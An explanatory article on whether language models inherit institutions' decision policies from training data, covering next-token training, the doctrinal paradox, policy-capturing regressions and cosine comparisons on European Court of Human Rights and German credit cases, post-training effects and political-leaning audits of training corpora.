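# How training data passes an institution's way of deciding on to a language model

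## What a model can take over from an institution

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to continue a passage and, after further training, to answer questions and carry out instructions. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Some of the training text comes from institutions. It includes court rulings, ministry guidance, scientific articles accepted by journal editors, and newspaper reports on all of these institutions. People now ask language models to judge the kinds of cases institutions judge, such as whether a trial took too long or whether a loan applicant is a good risk.

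A model's answer can agree with an institution's for several reasons. The answer may be the popular one, or the model may have stored that very ruling. Training may also have given the model something closer to the institution's way of deciding, including its prejudices, and the model will then apply it to people the institution never dealt with. Which of these happened matters equally to people who want a model to follow an institution's policy and to people who don't.

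### How a language model learns from text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The computation runs through billions of adjustable numbers, the model's parameters. (Engineers also call these numbers weights, which has nothing to do with the weight a judge gives to a piece of evidence.)

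Training starts from a corpus, a collection of documents. The model predicts the next token of a document, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual token more probable. The usual penalty for a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token. Suppose that 70 per cent of the documents on some question continue with "yes" and 30 per cent with "no", and that nothing else in the text distinguishes them. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61, using natural logarithms. The average is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.9. The model therefore lowers its penalty most by learning the share of each opinion in the corpus. If a single document appears many times, the model lowers its penalty most by storing it word for word. If the corpus holds thousands of different rulings that give the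 facts before the outcome, the model can lower its penalty by working out the outcome from the facts. The same training objective favours all three, and it leaves no record of which one has happened.

This first stage, pretraining, produces what developers call a base model. The public knows little about how most advanced models are developed, including what is in their training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception, because its developers published the data for every stage and the intermediate versions of the model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, of which 76 per cent come from web pages, 14 per cent from academic PDFs, 7 per cent from computer code and 0.04 per cent from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks.

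A corpus of this kind differs a good deal from the web. Ettinger and colleagues kept only English pages, which excludes a tribunal that publishes in Norwegian. They then removed duplicates, cutting the collection from 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. Finally, they repeated some of the remaining text, with up to seven copies of the pages their quality filter rated highest. If a thousand websites copied a press release word for word, deduplication would leave roughly one copy, but a thousand articles retelling it in different words would mostly remain.

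A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Everything developers do afterwards to shape its answers is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on a smaller set of examples, often requests paired with the wanted answers. In reinforcement learning, they let the model produce answers and reward the good ones, as judged by human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, by an automatic check. Outsiders can fine-tune too. A bank, for example, can train a finished model on its own loan files. If the bank supplies documents without prescribed answers and the model goes on predicting the next token as before, engineers call this continued pretraining.

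The boundary between the training stages has blurred. Ettinger and colleagues added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens after pretraining. More than half of those tokens came from sources they label synthetic, meaning that the text was generated by software, often by other language models. Some of this text consists of instructions with answers, which the developers included to prepare the model for post-training. Even a base model may therefore carry traces of how its developer wants it to respond.

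### The parts of a decision policy

An institution that decides many similar cases has a decision policy, whether or not anyone has written it down. The policy includes cues, which are the facts the institution takes into account, such as the length of a delay or an applicant's income. Each cue has a weight, which is how strongly it affects the decision. A threshold sets how strong the case for a yes must be before the institution says yes. Where several people decide together, the policy also needs a procedure for combining their judgements.

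Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, borrow a formula from the psychology of judgement that covers everything except the procedure:

J = β₀ + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + βₙCₙ

In the simplest version, each C is a cue, 1 if the fact is present and 0 if it is absent, and the β in front of it is its weight. If the decision-maker says yes whenever J is above zero, the constant β₀ determines how large the weighted sum of the cues must be for a yes. For example, suppose a judge holds a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Weights of 2 for each fact and a constant of −3 describe this judge, because both facts together give +1 and one alone gives −1. If the constant rises to −1 and the weights stay the same, one fact alone gives +1, so either fact is enough for liability. The formula is a simplification. A court may treat a delay as grave only if the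 applicant was in prison at the time, and a sum of separate cues cannot express that.

Weller and Barkett estimate the weights from past decisions because an organisation's rulebook does not contain all of them. Much of what an organisation knows lies in practice and professional judgement, which nobody can spell out completely. They also distrust a simple count of correct answers, because a model can reach the right decision by relying on cues that the organisation hardly considers, which the count would not reveal. Instead, they compare the organisation's weights with the model's directly, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

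Their credit data also show how much two deciders can differ in how readily they say yes. They gave five models the same 600 loan applicants, half of them good risks according to the historical record. DeepSeek-v3.2 classed 5.5 per cent as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini 68 per cent, and both were right about half the time. Approval rates alone cannot isolate the threshold, since different weights on the criteria could produce the same gap. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) comes closer to isolating it in human experts. Physicians and psychologists rated people's level of functioning about equally, yet the physicians granted a disability benefit less often, which suggests that they set a higher bar. With 33 experts and a p-value of .036, though, the finding is weak support for any general claim about the two professions.

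### The doctrinal paradox

The procedure is the easiest part of a decision policy to overlook, and an example from law shows why it cannot be inferred from the members' opinions. Two American legal scholars, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, first described the problem in 1986. Three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

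| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The court can have each judge decide the whole case and then count the votes on liability, in which case the defendant wins two to one. Or it can vote separately on the contract and the breach and apply the law to the results. Each premise then passes two to one, and the defendant is liable. *Paradoxes*, a short introduction to the theory of collective judgement, calls these the conclusion-based and premise-based procedures. All three judges apply the same policy to the facts, the "both" rule with weights of 2 and a constant of −3, and disagree only about what happened. The verdict depends on the voting procedure, which a survey of the judges' opinions on liability would not reveal.

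Voting on the premises and voting on the outcome usually give the same result, as Kornhauser and Sager (2004) acknowledge in *The Many as One*. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) notes that when the law requires both premises, the two procedures can differ in only one direction. If a majority finds the defendant liable, those judges accept both premises, so each premise has a majority as well. Premise voting therefore finds for the claimant at least as often as outcome voting. When either premise is enough for liability, outcome voting finds for the claimant at least as often as premise voting.

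The gap can be wider than in the contract case. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three workers who must decide whether to give up a pay rise in order to buy a safety device. They should do so if the danger is serious, the device effective and the loss bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these three conditions, so each condition has a majority of two while all three workers reject the sacrifice. A premise-based vote would commit the group to something that not one member wants. List and Pettit prove that majority voting is not the only culprit: no systematic procedure that meets a few mild conditions will always turn rational individual judgements into a rational collective set. (This broader problem usually goes by the name of discursive dilemma, and Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*,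 insists on keeping it apart from the doctrinal paradox.)

Some groups have no such structure to pass on. Kornhauser and Sager argue that when three friends pick a restaurant, only their final preferences count, and it would be odd to overrule one of them because her reasons were unusual. The paradox is a problem for bodies that have to judge by reasons, such as courts and promotion committees.

Suppose a model has learned from the writings of judges A, B and C. A model that learned only the most common opinion would answer that the defendant is not liable, since two of the three judges think so. A model that learned the premise-by-premise procedure would answer that the defendant is liable. If asked about each issue separately, the first model would say that there was a contract and a breach but no liability, which contradicts the law that all three judges accept. In the workplace case,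 a model could not have learned the premise-based answer by copying someone's opinion, because nobody held it.

A single answer of "liable" is still weak evidence that a model has learned how this court votes. In premise-based voting, the group derives the verdict from the premises, but only a minority of its members do so themselves, as *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) makes explicit. A computer program can take the same step by ordinary logic. A model that had absorbed the common opinion on the contract and on the breach, and then applied the law, would answer "liable" even if it had learned nothing about the court's voting method.

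The opposite difficulty arises with courts that vote on outcomes, including the best-studied one, the US Supreme Court. Scholars have found scores of these dilemmas there, and according to *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, lawyers have each time credited the Court with the judgment that most of the justices preferred. For such a court, the inherited procedure and the common opinion among its judges give the same answer. To separate the two, a tester has to invent panels, tell the model what each judge found, and choose findings that make the panel's majority disagree with what most people would think of the case. A model that has learned to count votes on the outcome will then agree with the panel's majority, while one that merely repeats common opinion will agree with the public.

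### Four explanations of one answer

Different causes can also produce the same agreement between a model and an institution. Suppose a model reads the facts of a criminal case that took nine years to come to judgment and answers that the state violated the right to a fair trial, as the European Court of Human Rights had ruled. Most people who write about nine-year trials may call them unfair, and the model may have picked up that view. It may have memorised the ruling from the corpus. It may have inherited the court's decision policy and weighed the delay as the court does. Or the developer may have added a rule in post-training, for example to side with the individual in disputes with the state. These explanations predict different answers when a tester alters the case.

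| Source of the answer | One fact changes | Only the wording changes | The case is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common view | Answer moves only if popular opinion turns on that fact | Answer stays | Popular answer, even where the institution decides otherwise |
| Memorised text | Answer stays with the old ruling | Answer becomes unreliable once names, dates and set phrases are gone | No stored answer to recall; agreement drops |
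| Inherited decision policy | Answer moves as the institution's past decisions imply | Answer stays | Institution's answer, even where it is unpopular |
| Developer's rule | Answer moves only if the fact falls under the rule | Answer stays as long as the rule still recognisably applies | Same rule, whichever institution would decide the case |

In the nine-year case, a tester might add that the defendant's own lawyers caused most of the delay. If the court's past decisions hold such delays against the applicant, a model with the court's policy should become less inclined to find a violation, by about as much as those decisions imply. The added sentence should make no difference if the model is reciting the old ruling or following a rule that favours individuals over states. Public opinion could go either way on the point, so this is a poor test of the first explanation. A better test would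 add a fact that matters greatly to the court and hardly at all to the public.

Such facts are hard to find because institutions often decide as most people would, and the first and third rows of the table are then the same. Only cases where the institution and the public disagree can show which of the two the model follows. The cases must also be new to the model, not just to the tester. A case that the court decided years ago may be in the training data, so the tester should use cases decided after that data ends, or invented ones.

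Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, built a test along these lines for an office assistant that must choose among seven actions, such as answering, asking for a missing fact or refusing. A hidden program computes the correct action from a list of conditions, so no human or model supplies the answer key. Thirty pairs of items differ in exactly one condition, and the correct action changes with it. Fifteen other pairs differ only in style of speech, and the correct action stays the same. These style pairs turned out to be easy to design badly. In the group of items that contained all fifteen, a crude classifier that saw only the customer's request picked the correct action 73 per cent of the time, so a model could pass the wording test there without having read the policy.

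Han and colleagues tested one Korean model with 27 billion parameters. On policies it had been trained for, it chose correctly in 94.1 per cent of cases when it had to answer at once and in 93.5 per cent when it could reason first, a difference too small to detect. On 300 items with unfamiliar policies, it was right in only 70.7 per cent of cases when it answered at once, and reasoning added 17.3 percentage points. The drop between the two sets of items is hard to interpret because they differ in more than familiarity. The gain from reasoning is easier to interpret because it comes from the same items. A natural reading is that training had given the model habits that worked well under the old policies, but that it had to work through the text of a new one. For the last column of the table, a new case under a familiar policy is therefore a separate test from a new policy. Only the first can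 show that a model has inherited a policy, because the second measures how well it follows written instructions.

A developer's rule leaves another trace because it enters the model late in training. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their finished versions, and for the OLMo and Apertus models also with the versions saved after each step of post-training. A tester can put the nine-year case to each version in turn. If the base model has no leaning and one appears after the second step, pretraining alone did not produce it. This shows when the leaning appeared but does not fully explain it. Midtraining like OLMo's already puts instructions and answers into the base model, and a bank that fine-tunes a finished model on its loan files adds an institution's policy at the stage where a tester would look for the developer's.

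### Four routes into the training data

The most obvious way for a model to learn how an institution decides is from the institution's own texts, such as judgments, manuals, guidelines and press releases. These give the official rules and sometimes the reasons in a particular case. They rarely show how much each reason counts, and they can be inconsistent where the institution was. In the US Supreme Court's dilemma cases, a majority may back the outcome even though a majority rejects each reason for it. The legal scholars surveyed in *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* report that such decisions make confusing precedents, and a model that learns from these opinions has to deal with the same confusion.

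Decision records, the second route, contain past cases and their outcomes. They reflect the unwritten parts of a policy, including those an institution would not admit to in a manual. In the bank decisions that Weller and Barkett analysed, the applicant's sex and marital status counted about as much as housing. Courts publish many of their records, but banks and welfare offices do not, and developers filter out some of what leaks. When preparing the PDFs for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed documents with personal information unless they were of a type intended for publication. They give a bank statement as an example of a document a model should not learn from. A model will therefore learn from private records mostly when their owner trains it on them.

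Training data also includes text that others write under an institution's influence. Law textbooks explain what a court will accept, and applicants draft their claims accordingly. Newspapers repeat a ministry's phrases, and state media can spread a government's line through thousands of pages that do not bear its name. Such text seems more likely to pass on an institution's views than the weight it gives to different facts. A newspaper reporting that a court found a violation will usually leave out most of the facts the court weighed.

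The last route is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It requires no text from the institution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Olmo 3's midtraining data include 246 million tokens of reasoning from Google's Gemini and 1.87 billion from Alibaba's QwQ. If a teacher already follows an institution's rules, its student may pick them up from answers that never mention the institution, and a search of the student's training data for the institution's name would then find nothing.

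## Testing whether a model weighs cases as an institution does

Changing one fact in one case shows how a model treats that fact, but a court or a bank takes dozens of facts into account. Psychologists who study doctors and managers use a method called policy capturing, in which they collect many of their subjects' decisions and statistically estimate the weights of all the facts at once. A tester can do this for both an institution and a language model, then compare the two sets of weights.

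### From past cases to a list of weights

Weller and Barkett build on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. In this model, a person judges something they cannot observe directly, such as whether a patient is depressed, from cues they can observe, such as how the patient sleeps. The cues stand between the world and the judgement like a lens. The model distinguishes how strongly each cue is connected with the truth from how much it influences the judgement. A poor judge may rely on cues that have nothing to do with the truth.

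The same set-up can compare two deciders. Smith, Gilhooly and Walker (2003), whom Weller and Barkett cite as a precedent, compared guidelines for treating depression with the prescribing habits of individual practitioners. Weller and Barkett replace the guidelines with an institution's past decisions and the practitioners with a language model.

First, someone codes the files by reading each one and recording every cue as a number. A cue with several categories, such as type of housing, becomes several columns of ones and zeros. The tester then rescales all the columns to the same spread so that a weight per year of age can be compared with a weight for owning a home.

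Next, a logistic regression turns the weighted sum J of the cues into a probability of a yes:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−J))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a sum of 2 gives 88 per cent. The computer looks for the weights that make the institution's actual decisions most probable. With dozens of cues, some weights would be large by chance, so Weller and Barkett use a version called ridge regression, which adds a penalty that grows with the squares of the weights. A weight then stays large only if it improves the predictions across many cases.

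Finally, the tester gives the model the same cases without their outcomes, records its answers, and fits the same regression to them. The regression does not use the model's explanations.

### Comparing two lists

For institutional weights a₁ to aₙ and model weights b₁ to bₙ, the cosine that Weller and Barkett use is

cos θ = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) · √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The cosine is 1 if one list of weights is a positive multiple of the other, 0 if the lists are orthogonal and −1 if one is a negative multiple of the other.

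Suppose a tribunal that hears complaints about slow trials gives a long delay a weight of 2, the lack of a lawyer 1, and the applicant's being in prison 0. A model gives the same cues, in the same order, weights of 0, 1 and 2. The cosine is the dot product of the two lists, 2×0 + 1×1 + 0×2 = 1, divided by the product of their lengths, √5 × √5 = 5, which gives 0.2.

Suppose the tribunal and the model both find for the applicant whenever the weighted sum exceeds 1.5. They reach the same sum, and so the same decision, for a prisoner who has waited a long time and for a free applicant who has not. But a free applicant with a long delay wins before the tribunal and loses under the model, and the reverse is true for a prisoner with a short delay. If the delay and prison cues coincide in 95 of 100 files, the model will decide those 95 correctly and the other five wrongly.

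The cosine can also overstate agreement, because it leaves out the constant that sets the threshold. In the contract example, the judge who requires both facts and the judge who accepts either one differ only in that constant. Their weights are the same, so the cosine is 1, yet they disagree about every case in which only one fact is present. A report of similar weights should therefore also include the rate of yes answers.

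### The lens model equation

Psychologists have an older way of relating shared weights to agreement. In the lens model equation, as *Represented but misread* sets it out,

rₐ = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

Achievement, rₐ, is usually the correlation between a judge's answers and the truth. Here it is the correlation between the model's answers and the institution's decisions. Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues, fitted by regression, predicts the institution's decisions, and Rₛ does the same for the model's answers. The matching index, G, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and C is the correlation between the errors in those predictions.

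Suppose Rₑ is 0.5, Rₛ is 0.9 and C is zero. A model with exactly the institution's weights (G = 1) will then have an achievement of only 0.45, because the coded cues predict the institution's rulings weakly. C measures agreement that a weighted sum of the cues does not explain. This agreement could come from a fact that nobody coded, a combination of facts that a sum cannot express, or rulings the model has memorised.

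G equals the cosine when the rescaled cues are uncorrelated. In the tribunal example, if delay and prison have correlation ρ and the lawyer cue is independent of both, then G = (1 + 4ρ)/5, which is 0.2 when ρ is zero and 0.92 when ρ is 0.9. G measures how far two deciders agree on the mix of cases that actually arises. The cosine is stricter because it also reflects what would happen if cues that usually occur together did not.

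The test can only be strict if the data contain some cases where one cue is present without the other. If every prisoner had waited a long time and nobody else had, no regression could separate the effects of the two cues. Ridge regression would split the weight evenly between them, both lists of weights would be roughly (1, 1, 1), and the cosine would rise from 0.2 to 1 even though neither decider had changed.

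### Ten models and the right to a fair trial

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing within a reasonable time. Weller and Barkett took 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights under this article, half of which found a violation. They described each case by 45 yes-or-no cues, grouped into nine families that include delay, access to counsel, and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten models decided each case from these cues.

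Without any guidance, the models varied widely in their cosine similarity to the court. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.844, Grok 4.1 Fast 0.842, GPT-5.4 0.824, Qwen 3.6 Plus 0.750, Gemma 4 0.710 and Minimax M2.7 0.592. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-v3.2 were close to zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.057 and GPT-5.4-nano −0.211. Neither a model's price nor its general benchmark results predicted its rank.

Weller and Barkett then put the court's estimated weights into the prompt in words, describing each cue as a strong, moderate or weak indicator. Eight of the ten models moved towards the court. For five of them, the published changes give these cosines:

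| Model | No guidance | Court's weights described |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.824 | 0.869 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.592 | 0.768 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.057 | 0.625 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.211 | 0.695 |

Only the gains of the lower three models are statistically significant. The gains show how well a model follows written weights, so only the column without guidance is relevant to what the model has inherited from its training data.

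A further prompt gave each model the differences between its weights and the court's, with instructions to correct itself. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's cosine by 0.755, a larger gain than the plain description produced. The cosine for Grok 4.1 Fast, which had started among the best, fell by 0.346.

Similarity also correlated with accuracy, at 0.85, but this is weaker evidence than the figure suggests. The thirty points behind it are not independent, because each of the ten models supplies three, one per prompt. The lens model equation also predicts much of the result. Rₑ is the same for every model because the court and the cases are the same, so if the models are about equally consistent, achievement has to rise with G. Weller and Barkett estimated the court's weights from the same decisions they used to score accuracy, so a strong correlation is largely to be expected from the arithmetic.

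### How good is the portrait of the court?

All the cosines depend on how GPT-5.4-mini coded the cases, and the same model scored highest. It may have had an advantage, because it probably interprets a label such as "serious delay" the same way it did when coding. But this cannot explain much of the ranking, since Grok 4.1 Fast comes from another company and is only 0.002 behind, while GPT-5.4-nano comes from the same company and is last. Coding errors are a more serious worry, because they would distort the court's weights in all ten comparisons. To check whether the ranking holds, the tester could have lawyers code a sample of the cases by hand or have a different model code all of them.

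The court's own regression is also rather weak. Its AUC is 0.714, which means that it scores a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen non-violation 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The 45 weights therefore miss much of what the court does, and a model with a cosine of 0.844 resembles only the part that they capture. The rest may lie in facts outside the codebook or in combinations of facts, as Weller and Barkett acknowledge. It may also lie in changes of doctrine or differences between benches, which a single list of weights averages away.

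Chance errors in the weights also affect the cosine. Regressions on two separate halves of the court's decisions would give somewhat different lists of weights, and the cosine between those lists would indicate how high even a perfect imitator could score. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether 0.844 is close to the highest achievable score or well below it.

### The bank data record repayment

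The same procedure gave very different results on loans. Five of the models judged 600 applicants from a well-known German dataset of 1,000 borrowers. Without guidance, their cosines ranged from −0.246 to +0.057. Describing the bank's weights in the prompt raised every model's cosine, but the highest was still only 0.207. The models classified between 44 and 54 per cent of the cases correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent for the regression on the bank's data.

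Regressions on the models' own answers had AUCs between 0.907 and 0.944, so each model was applying a set of weights quite consistently rather than guessing, but the weights were wrong. Similarity and accuracy were not reliably linked this time, since their correlation falls from 0.77 to 0.36 without GPT-5.4-nano.

Weller and Barkett think the difference comes from the institutions. In their view, Article 6 is a stable public doctrine that models can learn in pretraining, whereas the bank's policy mixed valid signs of risk with the social prejudices of its time. Their data cannot support this explanation because the dataset contains no lending policy.

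Weller and Barkett treat the labels "good" and "bad" as credit officers' decisions, but everyone in the data had received a loan, and the labels record whether they then complied with the contract. The mistake is easy to make from the release they cite, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), because its description mentions only good and bad credit risks. A corrected version, the repository's *South German Credit* (2019), defines the label with a question: "Has the credit contract been complied with (good) or not (bad)?" R Documentation's *Credit Score Data From a South German Bank* likewise lists 700 good payers and 300 bad payers.

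In Brunswik's terms, the regression describes how the cues relate to repayment, not how the officers used them. Housing would get a weight if home owners repaid more often, even if an officer had ignored it. If the officers had turned away nearly everyone with an unsteady job, the remaining borrowers would differ little in that respect, and a cue that mattered greatly to the bank might get hardly any weight. The low cosines show that five language models were bad at predicting who would repay a loan in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. (Weller and Barkett place the decisions in the 1990s, when the dataset was released.) It is still unknown whether the models would have resembled the bank's officers.

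The supposed approval rate of 70 per cent comes from the sample's ratio of 700 good loans to 300 bad ones. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the sample contains far more bad loans than the bank's business did, so this ratio reflects how someone drew the sample. Weller and Barkett nevertheless told Grok 4.1 Fast that it was approving too few applicants by this standard. The share it classed as good risks rose from 37.5 per cent before the feedback to 99.5 per cent afterwards.

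The models may also have received false information about the applicants. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data researchers use to study discrimination by algorithms, reports that the 1994 release reverses the codes for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5 per cent of the borrowers appear to be German. If Weller and Barkett's prompts carried those labels, they described nearly every German borrower as a foreign worker. The loan amounts are not the real ones either, because they were put through an undocumented mathematical transformation. Such errors would push the cosines towards zero whatever the models had learned about credit.

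### Did the models resist discrimination?

For loans, Weller and Barkett measured the share of each weight list that falls on a given cue, including attributes that anti-discrimination law protects. In the bank's data, the share was 0.16 for personal status and sex and 0.13 for being a foreign worker, close to housing (0.16) and length of employment (0.17). The models' average shares for the two protected attributes were lower, at 0.08 and 0.11 respectively.

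When the prompt described the bank's weights, the models adopted some of them. Their reliance on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, on the loan's duration from 0.06 to 0.18, and on its amount from 0.08 to 0.16. Reliance on foreign-worker status fell in four models and stayed the same in the fifth, and reliance on personal status and sex hardly changed. Weller and Barkett conclude that the models accepted the legitimate part of the policy and resisted the rest, perhaps because they had learned that sex and nationality should not affect credit.

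That may be so, but the labels weaken the argument considerably. The bank's figures record who repaid, so they are not evidence that its officers discriminated. They also cannot show the effect of sex, because the dataset uses the same code for single men and for women who are not single. Fewer than 5 per cent of the borrowers were foreign workers, so the estimated weight of foreign-worker status is based on a few dozen people.

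Another possible explanation is that the models came to rely more on a few prominent cues and neglected everything else in the description, protected or not. Housing and property would help test this, because they weigh about as much in the bank's data as personal status does but are not legally protected. If the models adopted the bank's weights for housing and property but not for the protected attributes, a refusal to discriminate would be the better explanation. Weller and Barkett say they cannot yet distinguish such a refusal from a general inability to adopt an arbitrary policy, and they leave the test to future work.

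They also report that Claude Haiku 4.5 described foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 per cent of cases, and contrast this with the low weights they estimated. The contrast depends on the prompt, because the model's estimated weight was 0.15 without guidance, slightly above the bank's own figure, and fell to 0.03 only after the model was given the bank's weights.

### Post-training can reverse the use of a cue

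The models in these comparisons were all finished products, so their weights reflect both pretraining and whatever developers did later. Jochen Laubrock's *Represented but misread* separates these effects by applying the lens model before and after post-training. The models judged whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. No institution is involved, so the text's true origin takes the place of the institution's decision.

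Laubrock measured 34 properties of 300 short chat messages, such as word length and the share of adjectives, and calculated the matching index G. Most base models had values between −0.28 and −0.04, which means they made little use of the cues. After post-training, G was −0.49 for Gemma 3 4B and −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B, and it was −0.57 for Apertus after supervised fine-tuning. These models had begun to use the cues in the wrong direction. They were more likely to answer "AI" when a message had longer words and more adjectives, although the human writers used more of both in these messages. In Gemma 3 12B, the correlation between word length and the answer "AI" rose from −0.04 to +0.24.

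The effect varied across models. Qwen3 was already at −0.53 before post-training and barely changed, while OLMo 2 ended at +0.37. When the models had to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, G fell from 0.83 to 0.26 in Gemma 3 4B and rose from 0.17 to 0.53 in Qwen3. Post-training can evidently change how a model uses cues in either direction, at least in models of this size (4 to 12 billion parameters). The regressions don't show whether the model responded to word length itself or to something correlated with it.

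Laubrock also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from a model's internal numbers. The probes distinguished human from AI texts well both before and after post-training, so the models contained the relevant information even when they answered incorrectly. A low similarity score therefore does not prove that a model learned nothing useful from its corpus. GPT-5.4-nano may have learned more than its score shows, since it readily adopted the court's weights when the prompt described them.

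In a further experiment, Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 judgments of news articles, with correct labels in one version and random labels in another. He scored the models by d′, which is 0 at chance and negative if a model tends to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. The model trained on correct labels scored 4.28 on new articles from the same source and 1.39 on textbook summaries, while the model trained on random labels scored 0.13 and 0.03. On the chat messages, the model trained on correct labels scored −0.58, because the features that suggest AI authorship in news articles suggest human authorship in chats. An institution that fine-tunes a model on its own outcomes runs a similar risk if it later uses the model for a different kind of case.

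### Where similar weights come from

Weller and Barkett describe a model's unguided answers as a reflection of what it learned in pretraining. Laubrock's results make that hard to assume, because a finished model can weigh factors in ways its base version did not. The comparison with the court included no base models, so it could not check for this difference.

Even a resemblance already present in the base model could come from the court's judgments, legal textbooks or common opinion. Memorised rulings are a less likely source in this study, because a profile of coded facts gives a model little to recognise a case by.

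Lay people could judge a sample of the same profiles, and a regression on their answers would give the public's weights. If those had a cosine of 0.8 with the court's, a model's 0.84 would be poor evidence that it had learned anything from the court. If the model's weights were close to the court's and the public's were far from both, the model probably would not have learned its weights from common opinion. It could still have learned them from the judgments, the textbooks or the developer's own training examples, and a regression on its answers cannot distinguish these sources because it would return the same weights in each case.

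## How common a view is in training data, and how much is enough

A regression on a model's answers cannot show whether they come from common opinion, but counting the training documents that express each view at least tells us which opinion was common. A view's prevalence is the share or number of training documents that express it.

Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so an auditor draws a random sample of documents and has a classifier, now usually another language model, label each one by its political leaning or stance on an issue. People label some of the documents by hand to find out how often the classifier is wrong. The auditor then asks the model about the same issues and compares its answers with how common each view is in the sample.

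### Left and right in six datasets

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) audited the training data of the open models Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They chose models whose training data do not overlap, so that a leaning common to all three could not come from a shared dataset. For Olmo 3, they could also examine the midtraining data, the supervised fine-tuning examples, and the pairs of better and worse answers used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair.

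They sampled about 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining data and about 200,000 from each of the other datasets, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled every document left, right or neutral. A document counted as political if either model labelled it left or right, and Gemma's label was used if one model chose left and the other chose right.

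| Training data | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon2, pretraining (RefinedWeb) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining (the Pile) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training data contain less than half as much political text as the pretraining data, but that text leans further left. Some of this text may have little to do with party politics. The keywords that Ceron and colleagues extracted from the fine-tuning data include "stereotypes", "harmful", "respect" and "request", which suggests that part of the political text consists of replies to offensive requests. If so, the skew partly reflects a developer's rule about how to answer such requests.

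The table probably understates the left, because on 2,923 news articles that people had also labelled, the classifier identified 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones. It is harder to tell how often the classifier mislabels neutral documents as political. It put 14 per cent of the neutral news articles on one side or the other, but its error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, since it labelled only about 5 per cent of the pretraining documents political. Even so, when about 95 per cent of documents are neutral, mislabelling one in a hundred of them would account for about a sixth of everything counted as political. A second check, on documents from Olmo's own pretraining data, does not help measure this error because it left out the neutral ones.

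Ceron and colleagues also compared news outlets and found that left-leaning ones supplied 1.34 per cent of RefinedWeb and right-leaning ones 0.22 per cent. This comparison is less independent than it looks, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list lean left and they counted only pages that the classifier had already labelled left or right. The direction of the skew is probably right, but the exact ratios are less certain.

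### Eight policy issues

A label of left or right is too coarse to set beside a model's answers, so Ceron and colleagues went on to classify stances on eight policies: more environmental protection, a larger welfare state, a liberal society (civil rights and protection of minorities), an open foreign policy, free-market economics, budget cuts, law and order, and limits on migration. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the corpus has a stance of

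(S − O) / (S + O)

In the Pile, 971 documents support a larger welfare state and 447 oppose it, which gives a score of 0.37. On limits to migration, 459 are in favour and 533 against, which gives −0.07. The score excludes documents that take no position, so it does not measure how often a corpus mentions an issue.

GPT-5.4-mini did the classifying, and its labels agreed fairly well with human labels, but the humans did not always agree with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between two annotators was 0.89 on environmental protection and only 0.48 on budget cuts.

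Ceron and colleagues measured the models' own stances using 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. They reworded and negated each statement, varied the instructions and sampled repeatedly, collecting 2,160 answers per statement. They then averaged the answers over each policy's statements to get a score between −1 and 1, the same range as for the corpora.

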